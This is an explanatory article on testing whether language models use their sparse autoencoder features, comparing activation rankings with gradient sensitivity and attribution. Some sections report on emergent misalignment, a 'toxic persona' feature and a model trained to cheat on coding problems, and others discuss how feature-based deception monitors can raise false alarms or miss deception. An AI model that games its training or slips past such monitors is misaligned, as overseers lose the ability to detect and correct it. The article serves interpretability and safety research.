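# Gradient tests of whether a model uses its sparse autoencoder features

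## Features that are present and features that are used

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers train SAEs for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network's internals produce its outputs. The units of the dictionary are called features, or latents in many papers. They often respond to things a person can name, such as a landmark, a bug in a program or a basketball team.

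A feature is *present* on an input if it is active there. It is *used* if its activity changes the model's later computation and, in the end, its output. A feature can be active on a text without affecting anything later in the model, so the claim that the model uses an active feature needs an argument, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that latents are "commonly interpreted as features used by the model during its computation".

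Two calculations that take fairly little compute might distinguish the features a model uses from those that are merely present. One takes the gradient of the model's output with respect to each feature. The other compares each feature's direction with the input weights of later layers. Both depend on how a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes information from layer to layer.

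### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer applies a linear projection to the stream, computes something from the result, and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, and the layers between them, called MLPs, process each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token.

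Because layers read the stream by projection, a layer doesn't have to respond to the whole vector. If a layer's input weights project a direction to zero, that direction has no effect on the layer, even if it makes up a large share of the stream. An attention head typically works in a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands.

Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream persists until a later layer deletes it. Suppose layer 3 writes a direction that only layer 5 reads. The direction may still be present at layer 12, and an SAE trained there will find it even though no layer after layer 5 reads it.

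There is some reason to expect few unused features in the residual stream. A single MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so space in the stream is scarce, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads delete what other components have written. But scarcity suggests at most that some later component reads a typical direction on some inputs, not that the direction affects the output on the input at hand.

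### What an SAE learns, and from what

A single coordinate of the residual stream rarely means anything by itself. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are nearly but not quite at right angles. An SAE tries to recover these directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design, which they applied to the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder takes the residual stream vector x and computes an activation for every feature:

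f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n

The number f_i is the activation of feature i, and the vector d_i is its decoder direction, which is the same on every input. Training adjusts the weights so as to make this quantity small, on average over many tokens:

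‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1‖d_1‖ + … + f_n‖d_n‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the lengths ‖d_i‖, the SAE could reduce the penalty by using tiny activations and very long decoder directions. From here on, decoder directions have length 1. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each of them fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

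Other designs get their sparsity differently. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK autoencoder on GPT-4. It keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero below it. Both are still trained to reconstruct x.

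An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the remainder is the error term, e = x − x̂, which some researchers call the SAE's dark matter. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the unexplained variance into features missing from the dictionary, a part that a linear map can predict, and a part that it cannot. The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. An older metric compares this damage with the damage from removing the stream entirely, and the same autoencoder scores 98.2% on it. Gao and colleagues distrust that figure because removing the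 stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

The training objective depends only on the vector x, its reconstruction and the activations, not on later layers. The reconstruction term pushes the SAE only towards features that are, in the phrase of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), "present in the input activations". Templeton and colleagues call their objective only a proxy for what they want. Gao and colleagues use an extreme case to show how loose a proxy it can be. An infinitely wide autoencoder that allows one active feature per token could reconstruct every vector exactly by keeping a separate direction for each, but it would have no interesting structure.

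Leaving the later layers out matters because equal errors in x can do unequal damage to the output. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random perturbations to the activations of language models and measured the change in prediction loss. The size of a perturbation was only weakly correlated with the size of its effect, which could differ by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the direction. Ordinary training therefore encourages an SAE with a limited dictionary to leave out a feature with small activations and a large influence on the output, and to use its capacity on one with large activations that has little effect on later layers. Olmo and colleagues describe a feature as both a representation of the input and an action on the output, and ordinary training accounts only for the first role.

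Finding a direction in a model's activations does not show that the direction serves a purpose in the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a relevant theoretical result by Hänni and colleagues from 2024. Suitable one-layer networks with random weights make the logical AND of every pair of their inputs readable from the activations, to a good approximation. A probe would find these ANDs, even though nobody trained the networks to compute them and nothing downstream depends on them.

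### Gradients, ablation and steering

Testing whether a model uses a feature requires choosing an output metric, M, the single number whose change counts as an effect. M might be the difference between the logits of two possible next words, or the log-loss on a given completion. A feature can matter a good deal for one metric and not at all for another.

The gradient of M at a point in the network is the list of rates at which M changes as each number there changes slightly. A single backward pass through the model computes all of these rates. They can be used to calculate the sensitivity of M to any feature, meaning the change in M per unit of extra activation along that feature's decoder direction. This works for inactive features too, because the gradient gives the effect of adding a small amount of a direction even where none is present.

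To ablate a feature, experimenters remove it and run the rest of the model. In zero ablation they set f_i to zero, which subtracts f_i d_i from the residual stream, and in mean ablation they set it to the feature's average activation. They normally compute the error term e on the unedited input and add it back, so that the model with the SAE inserted behaves exactly like the original until they change a feature. Without this step, every ablation would also measure the damage from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

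Researchers steer a model's output by adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, or by clamping the feature to a chosen value. These interventions are often large. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) treat ablation and steering as the same kind of edit, in which a vector is added to the activations. The experimenter chooses the vector's length in steering, but in ablation the length depends on how active the feature is on the prompt, so zero-ablating an inactive feature does nothing.

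### Three features, three rankings

A small invented case shows how far apart the rankings can come. Take a residual stream with three dimensions and an SAE whose three decoder directions are at right angles to one another. On some input the activations are 10, 2 and 0. The rest of the model is a single linear step:

M = 0·f_1 + 3·f_2 + 5·f_3

On this input M = 0·10 + 3·2 + 5·0 = 6.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
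|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Attribution | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| M after zero ablation | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| M after adding one unit | 6 | 9 | 11 |

Feature 1 has the highest activation, by a factor of five, and feature 3 has the highest sensitivity. Feature 2 has the highest attribution, which here is sensitivity times activation, and it is the only feature whose removal changes M.

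These rankings are all correct, but they measure different things. One measures whether a feature is active, as features 1 and 2 are. Another measures whether the model would respond to more of the feature, as it would for features 2 and 3. A third measures whether the model responded to the feature on this input, which it did only for feature 2. Feature 1 is present but unused, and feature 3 is inactive, although the model would respond to it.

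The same example shows which feature the training objective favors when the dictionary has room for only one direction. The squared length of x is 10² + 2² = 104. The dictionary would keep feature 1, because dropping feature 2 gives a squared error of 4, compared with 100 for dropping feature 1. The SAE would then explain 96% of the squared length of x, but M computed from its reconstruction would be 0 instead of 6.

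The verdict on feature 2 also depends on the baseline. If its activation is 2 on nearly every input, mean ablation leaves M unchanged, so by that test the feature contributes nothing unusual. Feature 3 is inactive on this input, so its activity can't affect M. But if its activation is usually 1, setting it to its average raises M from 6 to 11, so its absence does make a difference. Zero ablation compares a feature's activation with zero, while mean ablation compares it with its usual level, and which comparison is right depends on the purpose.

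The example is simpler than a real model. M is linear, so its gradient is constant and attribution gives the exact effect of removing a feature. In a real transformer, the gradient can change as the feature's value falls to zero. Real decoder directions also far outnumber the dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles, and an edit along one direction changes the encoder's activations for other features.

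The mismatch occurs in real models. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated each active feature in turn, measuring the effect on the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Albany". The ten features with the largest ablation effects included only three of the ten most active features, but eight of the ten with the highest attribution. The features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California both had top-five effects, yet ranked 70th and 97th by activation. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. When they changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Lakers feature still had a large effect but the California feature no longer did, as one would expect if ablation measures a feature's use on a particular input rather than its general connection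 with the subject.

Guo and colleagues report a sharper contrast in Google's Gemma 2 9B, which gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features with a statistic that relates activations to outputs across prompts, without using gradients or interventions. Zero-ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Zero-ablating the 23rd-ranked feature changed the activations only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Guo and colleagues also selected this example after the fact, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but not how often.

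Feature 3 has a real counterpart in a smaller Gemma 2 model. Earlier work had singled out this feature because it is more active on names the model does not know. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) finds that very high values of the feature make the model abstain more often, but gives little sign that the values ordinary text produces affect whether it answers. Steering hard with the feature raised the share of questions about unknown entities that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When Che and Li instead set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, at the entity's last token, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The same edit at the much higher value that steering reaches raised it by 12 points.

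### Who needs to know the difference

Labels for features usually come from the texts that activate them most strongly. Such a label can accurately describe what activates a feature even if the feature has a different effect on the model's output, or none. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which interventions on features changed behaviour in ways that the activating texts did not predict. A careful labeller therefore also tests what the feature does when it is changed. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on many kinds of programming error, from division by zero to a misspelt variable name, and remarked that this showed only that the feature responds to bugs. They then clamped the feature to test its effect. At three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. At a strongly negative value,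 the model responded to code containing a real bug with the output the code would have had without it.

Whether a monitor needs to check that a feature is used, and not just present, depends on what it is meant to detect. If the aim is to notice that a conversation has turned to weapons, presence is enough, whether or not later layers respond to the feature. Presence is not enough if the aim is to catch the model in a deception. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for harmful AI may be active because the model is explaining to a person that its training made it harmless. A monitor that relies on activation would raise a false alarm in that case. It could also miss a weakly active feature that has most of the effect on the output, as feature 2 does in the example.

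People who steer models want a feature that moves the output, so feature 1 is no use to them. Feature 3 would serve them best, even though the model didn't use it on the original input. But because the model didn't use it, successful steering with feature 3 doesn't explain what the model did without steering.

Researchers look for the features that matter in four ways. The most common is to rank features by activation, or by how well their activations correlate with a label or an output. A second approach uses the gradient, either alone as sensitivity or combined with the activation as attribution. A third uses the weights. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes, an active feature adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, and one can calculate which attention heads and output tokens that direction aligns with, without running the model on any text. The fourth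 and strictest approach relies only on interventions and treats every other score as a guess about their results. It has the best claim to measure use directly, but it needs a separate run of the model for every active feature at every token, so Templeton and colleagues often used attribution first to decide which features to ablate.

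## The case for ranking features by their activations

To rank features by activation, a researcher runs the model and its SAE on some text and records each feature's activation, f_i, on every token. The researcher can then turn each feature's activations into a single score in several ways.

| Ranking | Score of feature i |
|---|---|
| Mean activation | Average of f_i over all tokens |
| Maximum activation | Largest f_i on any token |
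| Firing frequency | Share of tokens on which f_i is above zero |
| Difference between prompt sets | Average f_i on one set minus average f_i on another |
| Difference after fine-tuning | Average f_i in the fine-tuned model minus average f_i in the original, on the same prompts |
| Association with a label | Correlation between f_i and the label, or how well f_i separates texts with the label from texts without it |

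The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text without it, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Small choices in these calculations can change the result. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) scores a text by the average of a feature's three highest token activations, because one token can easily distort the maximum. For example, a feature that responds to Portuguese reached 5.56 on a lone Portuguese loanword in a control text, but stayed at around 2.96 on a whole Portuguese sentence. Scoring by the maximum would therefore rank the control text as more Portuguese than the sentence.

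Some rankings combine several contrasts. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares one pool of prompts with two others, standardizes each difference across the dictionary, and averages the two standardized differences. This favors features that set the first pool apart from both others. Other rankings use the timing of activations. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study models that control robots. They score a feature by how closely its activation follows a pulse or a step at key moments in the robot's movement, such as the release of an object.

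### Why activations might be enough

The main argument is that a long training run should remove most strong signals that no later layer reads. A transformer normalizes the residual stream before a layer reads it, so a strong signal makes everything else in the vector smaller. If no later layer reads that signal, shrinking it should usually lower the loss. Later layers therefore probably use a feature that has high activations.

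Some of Jin and colleagues' results fit this well. In the part of the robot model π0.5 that generates movements, they took the three features with the highest mean activation at each of four layers and zeroed them one at a time. The average success rate in simulation fell from 96.4% to 0.2% or less at every layer. Zeroing random active features lowered it by 0.7 to 23.4 percentage points. Part of the gap may arise because zeroing a more active feature makes a larger edit. The same ranking did much worse elsewhere. In π0.5's vision and language component, zeroing its top features lowered success by less than 3 points. In another robot model, OpenVLA, zeroing them lowered success by 4.5 points, compared with 19.2 for the top features by timing. A defender of activations can reply that the timing ranking uses no gradients either, so the lesson may be to choose a better activation statistic.

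Activations are also more convenient than gradients. To compute a gradient, a researcher has to choose an output metric and run a backward pass for each metric. Activations require neither, and a researcher who stores them can make new comparisons later without running the model again.

Activations also give each feature a label that a person can check by trying new texts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common labeling method, in which a language model reads ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not, then writes down what the first ten have in common. In one of Tan and colleagues' tasks, an AI agent looking for a cat feature found one with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats. The agent then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 24.54. It rejected the feature because the feature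 was detecting the letters "cat".

A reader commenting on *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, goes further. The reader argues that someone who knows every weight of a classifier that tells A from B still can't say whether it is safe unless they know what A and B are, which they have to learn from the data.

Finally, activations may reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure, because a researcher can check which features have become more active without first deciding what the model might be doing wrong. The best-known attempt to do this comes from OpenAI.

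### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for the features that cause it in GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million features at the model's middle layer.

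Researchers fine-tuned nine copies of the model on obviously bad advice or insecure code, then ran the copies and the original on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers. For each feature, they averaged the activation over all tokens outside the system message and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned models'. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases, about one in 2,100.

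The second stage tested these features by steering. Wang and colleagues added each decoder direction to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength, and a grader model scored the answers for misalignment. They took the 40 features with the strongest effects, tried 15 strengths for each, and used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Adding any of the ten features that remained made GPT-4o more misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

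The strongest of the ten features ranked tenth in the activation order. On ordinary text it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats on prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

They also found that steering the original model with the toxic persona feature lowered its loss on all the bad-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the good-advice ones. This fits the argument from training that the feature became more active because later layers respond to it in a way that helps the model fit the bad data.

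The study also gives some evidence that this ranking could help find unmeasured behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the toxic persona feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a model they had trained to cheat on coding problems, although that model scored zero on the same evaluation. When they repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, the four strongest features ranked between 45th and 73rd.

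Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of work could lead to an early-warning system, but they acknowledge theirs was a fairly easy case. They already knew the behaviour, a grader could recognize it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to stand out. The steering stage also needed a known behaviour to grade. For a behaviour nobody has identified, the method would produce a list of features to read through, but no test of which ones matter.

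*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the method on four open models. Its comparison model was fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, so that changes due to the field alone would cancel out. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no apparent connection with alignment, and many responded to things like the structure of a conversation. Vetter and colleagues read the labels and chose about 30 candidates per model. About a fifth of these made an aligned model misaligned when used for steering, but a feature's activation rank did not correlate with how well it steered.

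In three of the models they also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same lists. These produced average misalignment rates between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the features chosen by label. So within the lists, choosing by label found features that caused much more misalignment than random choice did. Labels of this kind come from the texts that activate a feature, so this still supports using activations, though not ranking features by how much their activations increase. The experiment doesn't show whether being on a list helps at all, because the random features came from the lists too.

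### Current tools and benchmarks

Other recent work relies on activations with less testing, or none. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for studying models that sort texts into categories. For each feature, SAEfarer collects the texts in which at least one token activates the feature and counts how the model classified them. A user who wants to know why a news classifier mistakes technology stories for business stories can rank features by the share of their activating texts that the model misclassifies this way.

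Kerrigan and colleagues note that this ranking counts a text the same whether the feature is barely or very active, although weak activations tend to be noisier. They also note that it shows only that a feature correlates with a mistake, not that it causes the mistake. A feature for financial language, for example, might be active on technology stories that the model misclassifies for some other reason.

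*SAEScientist-Bench* does include a causal test. An AI agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese or job postings, and searches 131,072 features of Gemma 2 9B for the one that fits best. Tan and colleagues compare its choice with a feature that experts selected. The overall score is the average of three parts, and two of them use only activations. One is based on the AUROC. The other compares the feature's rank by activation on texts about the concept, r, with the rank of the expert's feature, r_exp:

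Rank score = 100 × 2 r_exp / (r + r_exp)

The third part measures how much steering with the feature brings the concept into the model's answers. The best agent scored 92.91 on the AUROC part, close to the expert features' 98.92, but 31.47 on steering, where the expert features scored 57.75. Tan and colleagues conclude that finding a selective feature does not readily lead to one that steers well.

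Ranking features by strength can miss one that steers the model well. In one of their cases, Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated the texts perfectly and scored 88.8 on steering, slightly above the expert feature's 85.0. But its rank score was only 3.97, which by the formula puts it about 50 times further down the activation order. Its overall score was therefore 64.2, against 95.0 for the expert feature. Someone who looked only at the most active features for one to steer with would probably never have tried it.

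### Concepts in the data and concepts in the model

All these rankings assume that the features that activate strongly, or are strongly associated with some behaviour, tend to be the ones that influence the output. This is an empirical assumption, because activations at one layer do not show how later layers use them.

Firing frequency, at least, looks like a doubtful guide to which features matter. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares how often features fire with whether they count as causal, across 20 SAEs. In three SAE designs, features that fire rarely were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In TopK autoencoders the correlation was +0.74. The paper attributes this exception to the TopK rule, which ties how often a feature fires to its average activation. Average activation also affects the attribution score, so the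 positive correlation may partly result from how the study measured causality.

The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim raises a more basic problem in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...?* An SAE learns to compress activations, and a concept can be useful for compression just because it is common in the data. Heimersheim imagines a model trained without Wikipedia, and an SAE trained on its activations on text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE would probably find a feature for Wikipedia's citation format, but nothing in the model's training would have led it to set aside a direction for that format. The feature would activate on the right texts and have a correct label, yet still describe the data more than the model.

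The Apollo Research post gives a simple version of the same problem. Suppose a model treats two input numbers, x and y, as unrelated, but in the data the points (x, y) always lie on a complicated curve. The curve will show up in the activations, and someone who studies only activations may mistake it for something the model has learned.

Heimersheim's other example shows why this could matter for safety. Suppose an SAE trained on a model's play in the games Civilization and Risk finds a feature for "strategic deception". The model might have no such feature and instead deceive because of a more general feature for power dynamics. The deceptive moves in these two games would happen to cluster in one direction. A monitor that tracked that direction would miss deception from the same source in other settings.

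Heimersheim presents this as a worry rather than a finding, and grants that a model is likely to use concepts that are common in its own training data. The objection applies less to using SAEs only as a convenient way to describe or steer activations than to the stronger claim that SAE features are the units in which the model computes. As evidence for that stronger claim, Heimersheim would like to see someone tell five real SAE features from five invented ones without access to the dataset.

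Defenders of activation ranking can answer that it only produces a shortlist. Wang and colleagues could test 1,000 features by steering, but not 2.1 million, and the steering stage removed those with little effect. If a later test will catch the mistakes, it does little harm if most of the list is irrelevant. This answer works well for features with no effect, but less well for the deception example. A "strategic deception" direction that overlapped with the model's power-dynamics direction might well change the model's behaviour under steering, and so pass the test with the wrong label.

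The reply also doesn't help with used features that never reach the list, because nobody tests them. When Wang and colleagues ranked features on the fine-tuning data alone, two of their final ten fell outside the top 1,000. They could notice this only because the other ranking had already found them. In OpenAI's original ranking, a cutoff of 200, the number Vetter and colleagues used, would have excluded six of the ten. Fine-tuning can also change how later layers respond to a feature without changing how active it is, and ranking by difference in activation gives such a feature a score of zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, acknowledge that OpenAI's earlier method may miss the most causally relevant features, and report that a shortlist based on attribution contained more features that could steer the model.

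Sampling the features left off the list would not easily reveal the problem. If one in 10,000 of them could steer GPT-4o as strongly as the toxic persona feature, there would be about 210 such features, but a random sample of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of containing none.

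## The case for gradients: sensitivity and attribution

With gradients, one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate how much each feature affects the output on a given prompt. The search can therefore start from the whole dictionary instead of an activation-based shortlist, which may leave out relevant features.

### One backward pass scores every feature

Take the residual stream vector x at one token, at the SAE's layer. The rest of the model turns x into the output metric M. The backward pass computes the gradient g of M at x, which has one number for each dimension of the stream. As before, x is the SAE's reconstruction plus the error term:

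x = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + … + f_n d_n + e

Suppose f_i grows by a small amount h while the other activations and the error term e stay fixed. Then x moves by h d_i, and M changes by about h (g·d_i), where the dot product g·d_i multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Dividing by h gives the sensitivity, which is the chain rule applied to f_i:

∂M/∂f_i = g·d_i

If g = (2, −1, 0.5) and d_i = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6, so a small increase in the feature's activation raises M at a rate of 1.6 per unit. The calculation doesn't use the feature's current activation. The same g is used for every feature, so after the backward pass, computing each feature's sensitivity takes only a dot product.

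Each token t has its own gradient g_t. Attention carries information forward, so the gradient at an early token includes effects that reach M through later tokens.

Some researchers get the same numbers by inserting the SAE into the model. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) replaces x with x + x̂ − sg(x̂), where sg ("stop gradient") makes the software treat the second x̂ as a constant. The two copies of x̂ cancel in the forward pass, so the model's behavior doesn't change. In the backward pass, the gradient reaches the features through the first copy only.

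### From sensitivity to attribution

Since zero ablation subtracts f_i d_i from x, feature i contributes M(x) − M(x − f_i d_i) to the metric, which takes an extra forward pass to compute. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids that pass by assuming that M changes along a straight line with the slope it has at x:

M(x) − M(x − f_i d_i) ≈ f_i (g·d_i)

The right-hand side is the attribution. If the activation is 3 and the sensitivity is 1.6, the attribution is 4.8, so ablating the feature should lower M by about 4.8.

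Papers use different sign conventions. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) defines a feature's influence as the output with the feature minus the output without it, which gives +4.8 here. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) records the change caused by ablation, which gives −4.8. The choice doesn't affect a ranking by absolute value, but under the first definition the most positive scores belong to features that raised M, and under the second to features that lowered it.

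Dupre la Tour and Mossing derive a version for mean ablation. They write a for the residual stream vector, called x above, and ā for its average over a large set of prompts. Their metric is L, the log-loss on a completion, which falls as the completion becomes more likely, and g is the gradient of L. To remove a feature, they move the vector along d_i until its projection on d_i is ā·d_i instead of a·d_i. The vector moves by ((ā − a)·d_i) d_i, so to first order the loss changes by

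ΔL ≈ (g·d_i)((ā − a)·d_i) = −(g·d_i)((a − ā)·d_i)

The minus sign appears because the last step swaps a and ā. To check the sign, suppose a feature makes the completion more likely, with g·d_i = −0.3, and its projection is 4 while the average is 1. The score is −(−0.3)(4 − 1) = +0.9. Replacing the projection with its average should therefore raise the loss by 0.9, which would divide the completion's probability by about 2.5. A positive score means that the feature's current level supports the completion.

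However, that feature need not be active. The score is also +0.9 if the gradient is +0.3 and the projection is 3 below average. In that case the direction makes the completion less likely, and the prompt contains unusually little of it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe the top-scoring directions as active ones with a strongly negative gradient, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Finding only active features requires checking the gradient and the projection separately.

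Both formulas also assume that the slope stays roughly constant between the feature's actual value and its baseline, which fails if, for example, the output has saturated.

### When decoder directions overlap

Dupre la Tour and Mossing leave out the encoder for simplicity and use the projection a·d_i where the zero-ablation formula has f_i. The two are not the same. Because d_i has length 1,

a·d_i = f_i + (the sum of f_j (d_j·d_i) over all other features j) + b_dec·d_i + e·d_i

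Subtracting ā·d_i cancels the constant b_dec, but other features still contribute to the projection if their directions overlap with d_i.

A case with two dimensions and two features shows how much this can matter. Let M be twice the first coordinate, so g = (2, 0), and let d_1 = (1, 0). There is no offset or error term, and the baseline is zero.

| | d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), f_1 = 0, f_2 = 5 | d_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), f_1 = 3, f_2 = 5 |
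|---|---|---|
| Residual stream vector | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Projection on d_1 | 3 | 0 |
| Attribution of feature 1, using f_1 | 0 | 6 |
| Attribution of feature 1, using the projection | 6 | 0 |
| Fall in M after setting f_1 to zero | 0 | 6 |

In the first column, feature 1 is inactive, but the projection gives it an effect of 6 because feature 2 points partly the same way. In the second column, feature 1 is active and raises M by 6, but the projection is zero because feature 2 cancels feature 1's contribution to it.

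The projection is still informative about the model. In the first column, M depends on the part of the vector that lies along d_1, and removing that part would lower M from 6 to 0. But the SAE attributes that part to feature 2, so f_i is the better test of whether the model used a feature. The projection tests whether the model used a direction, regardless of which features contributed to it. In a large dictionary, one strongly active feature can raise the projection scores of a group of features with similar directions.

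### What could cause an output and what did

Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish the features that could most strongly cause a completion, which have high sensitivity, from those that did cause it, which have high attribution. For example, a feature for French text is probably inactive on an English prompt. If M is the logit of "Bonjour" minus the logit of "Hello", the feature's sensitivity may be high, because adding it would make a French greeting more likely, but with a zero baseline its attribution is zero. Like feature 3 in the earlier example, it is a good candidate for steering but can't explain why the model output "Hello".

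*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) offers some related evidence, though it studies single concept directions rather than ranking SAE features. For a concept chosen in advance, such as gender, it builds a direction from the difference between the model's gradients for "she" and for "he" in the same context, or from the corresponding difference in activations. Across 15 tasks and ten language models, gradient-based directions were best for changing the model's behaviour, and activation-based directions were best for detecting the concept. We would expect this if gradients indicate what could change an output and activations indicate what is present.

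Drechsel and Herbold also point out that the activations before the next word are the same whether that word will be "he" or "she". They had to add each word to the text before the activations differed. The gradients differ without this step because the word is part of the metric being differentiated. Similarly, ranking features by activation on a fixed prompt gives the same order whichever output is being studied, so it can't identify the features behind a particular choice.

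Shu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked different questions about the same passage. The most active half of the features overlapped by 90% from one question to the next, compared with 50% for the half with the highest attribution.

Even so, "did cause" is a strong claim to base on a first-order estimate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends treating high attributions as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* takes the same view and adds that missing an important component in such a search is worse than including an unimportant one.

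### Choosing a target

Attribution explains the value of a chosen metric, so the choice of metric can change which features rank highest. One common metric is the difference between two logits. For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", Nanda uses the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Features that make the model expect a name raise both logits about equally, so their effects mostly cancel, leaving the effects of features that favor one name over the other.

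Log-loss on "Mary" would depend on the features that make the model expect a name. It can also improve because of irrelevant changes, since probabilities must sum to 1. In Nanda's extreme case, the logit for Rome is 100 and all others are 0. Lowering Rome's logit to 0 makes Paris far more probable, although the model still doesn't favor Paris over Berlin. But log-loss applies to a completion of any length, whereas a logit difference compares single tokens, and few kinds of misbehaviour depend on a single token.

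The target can also be a later feature. Suppose feature j at a later layer has encoder direction w_j and is active. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) shows that the direct contribution of feature i to the encoder's value for feature j is then

f_i (d_i·w_j)

The activation f_i changes with the input, but the dot product depends only on the weights. The formula covers only direct effects through the residual stream, and it treats the normalization before each layer as a fixed scaling. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) traces indirect effects by repeating the step backwards, layer by layer. It uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what an MLP layer computes.

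If the target feature is inactive, its activation function blocks the gradient, and every earlier feature gets a score of zero. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) avoids this by using the residual stream's projection onto the target's decoder direction as the metric, because the projection has a gradient whether or not the feature is active. The target is then again a direction rather than a feature.

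A probe's output is a riskier target for attribution. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the SAE features of GPT-2 Small, and calculated attributions for the probes' outputs. They then steered the model with each of 116 features and measured its preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The rank correlation between gradient-based attribution and the size of the steering effect was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.20 for a small neural network.

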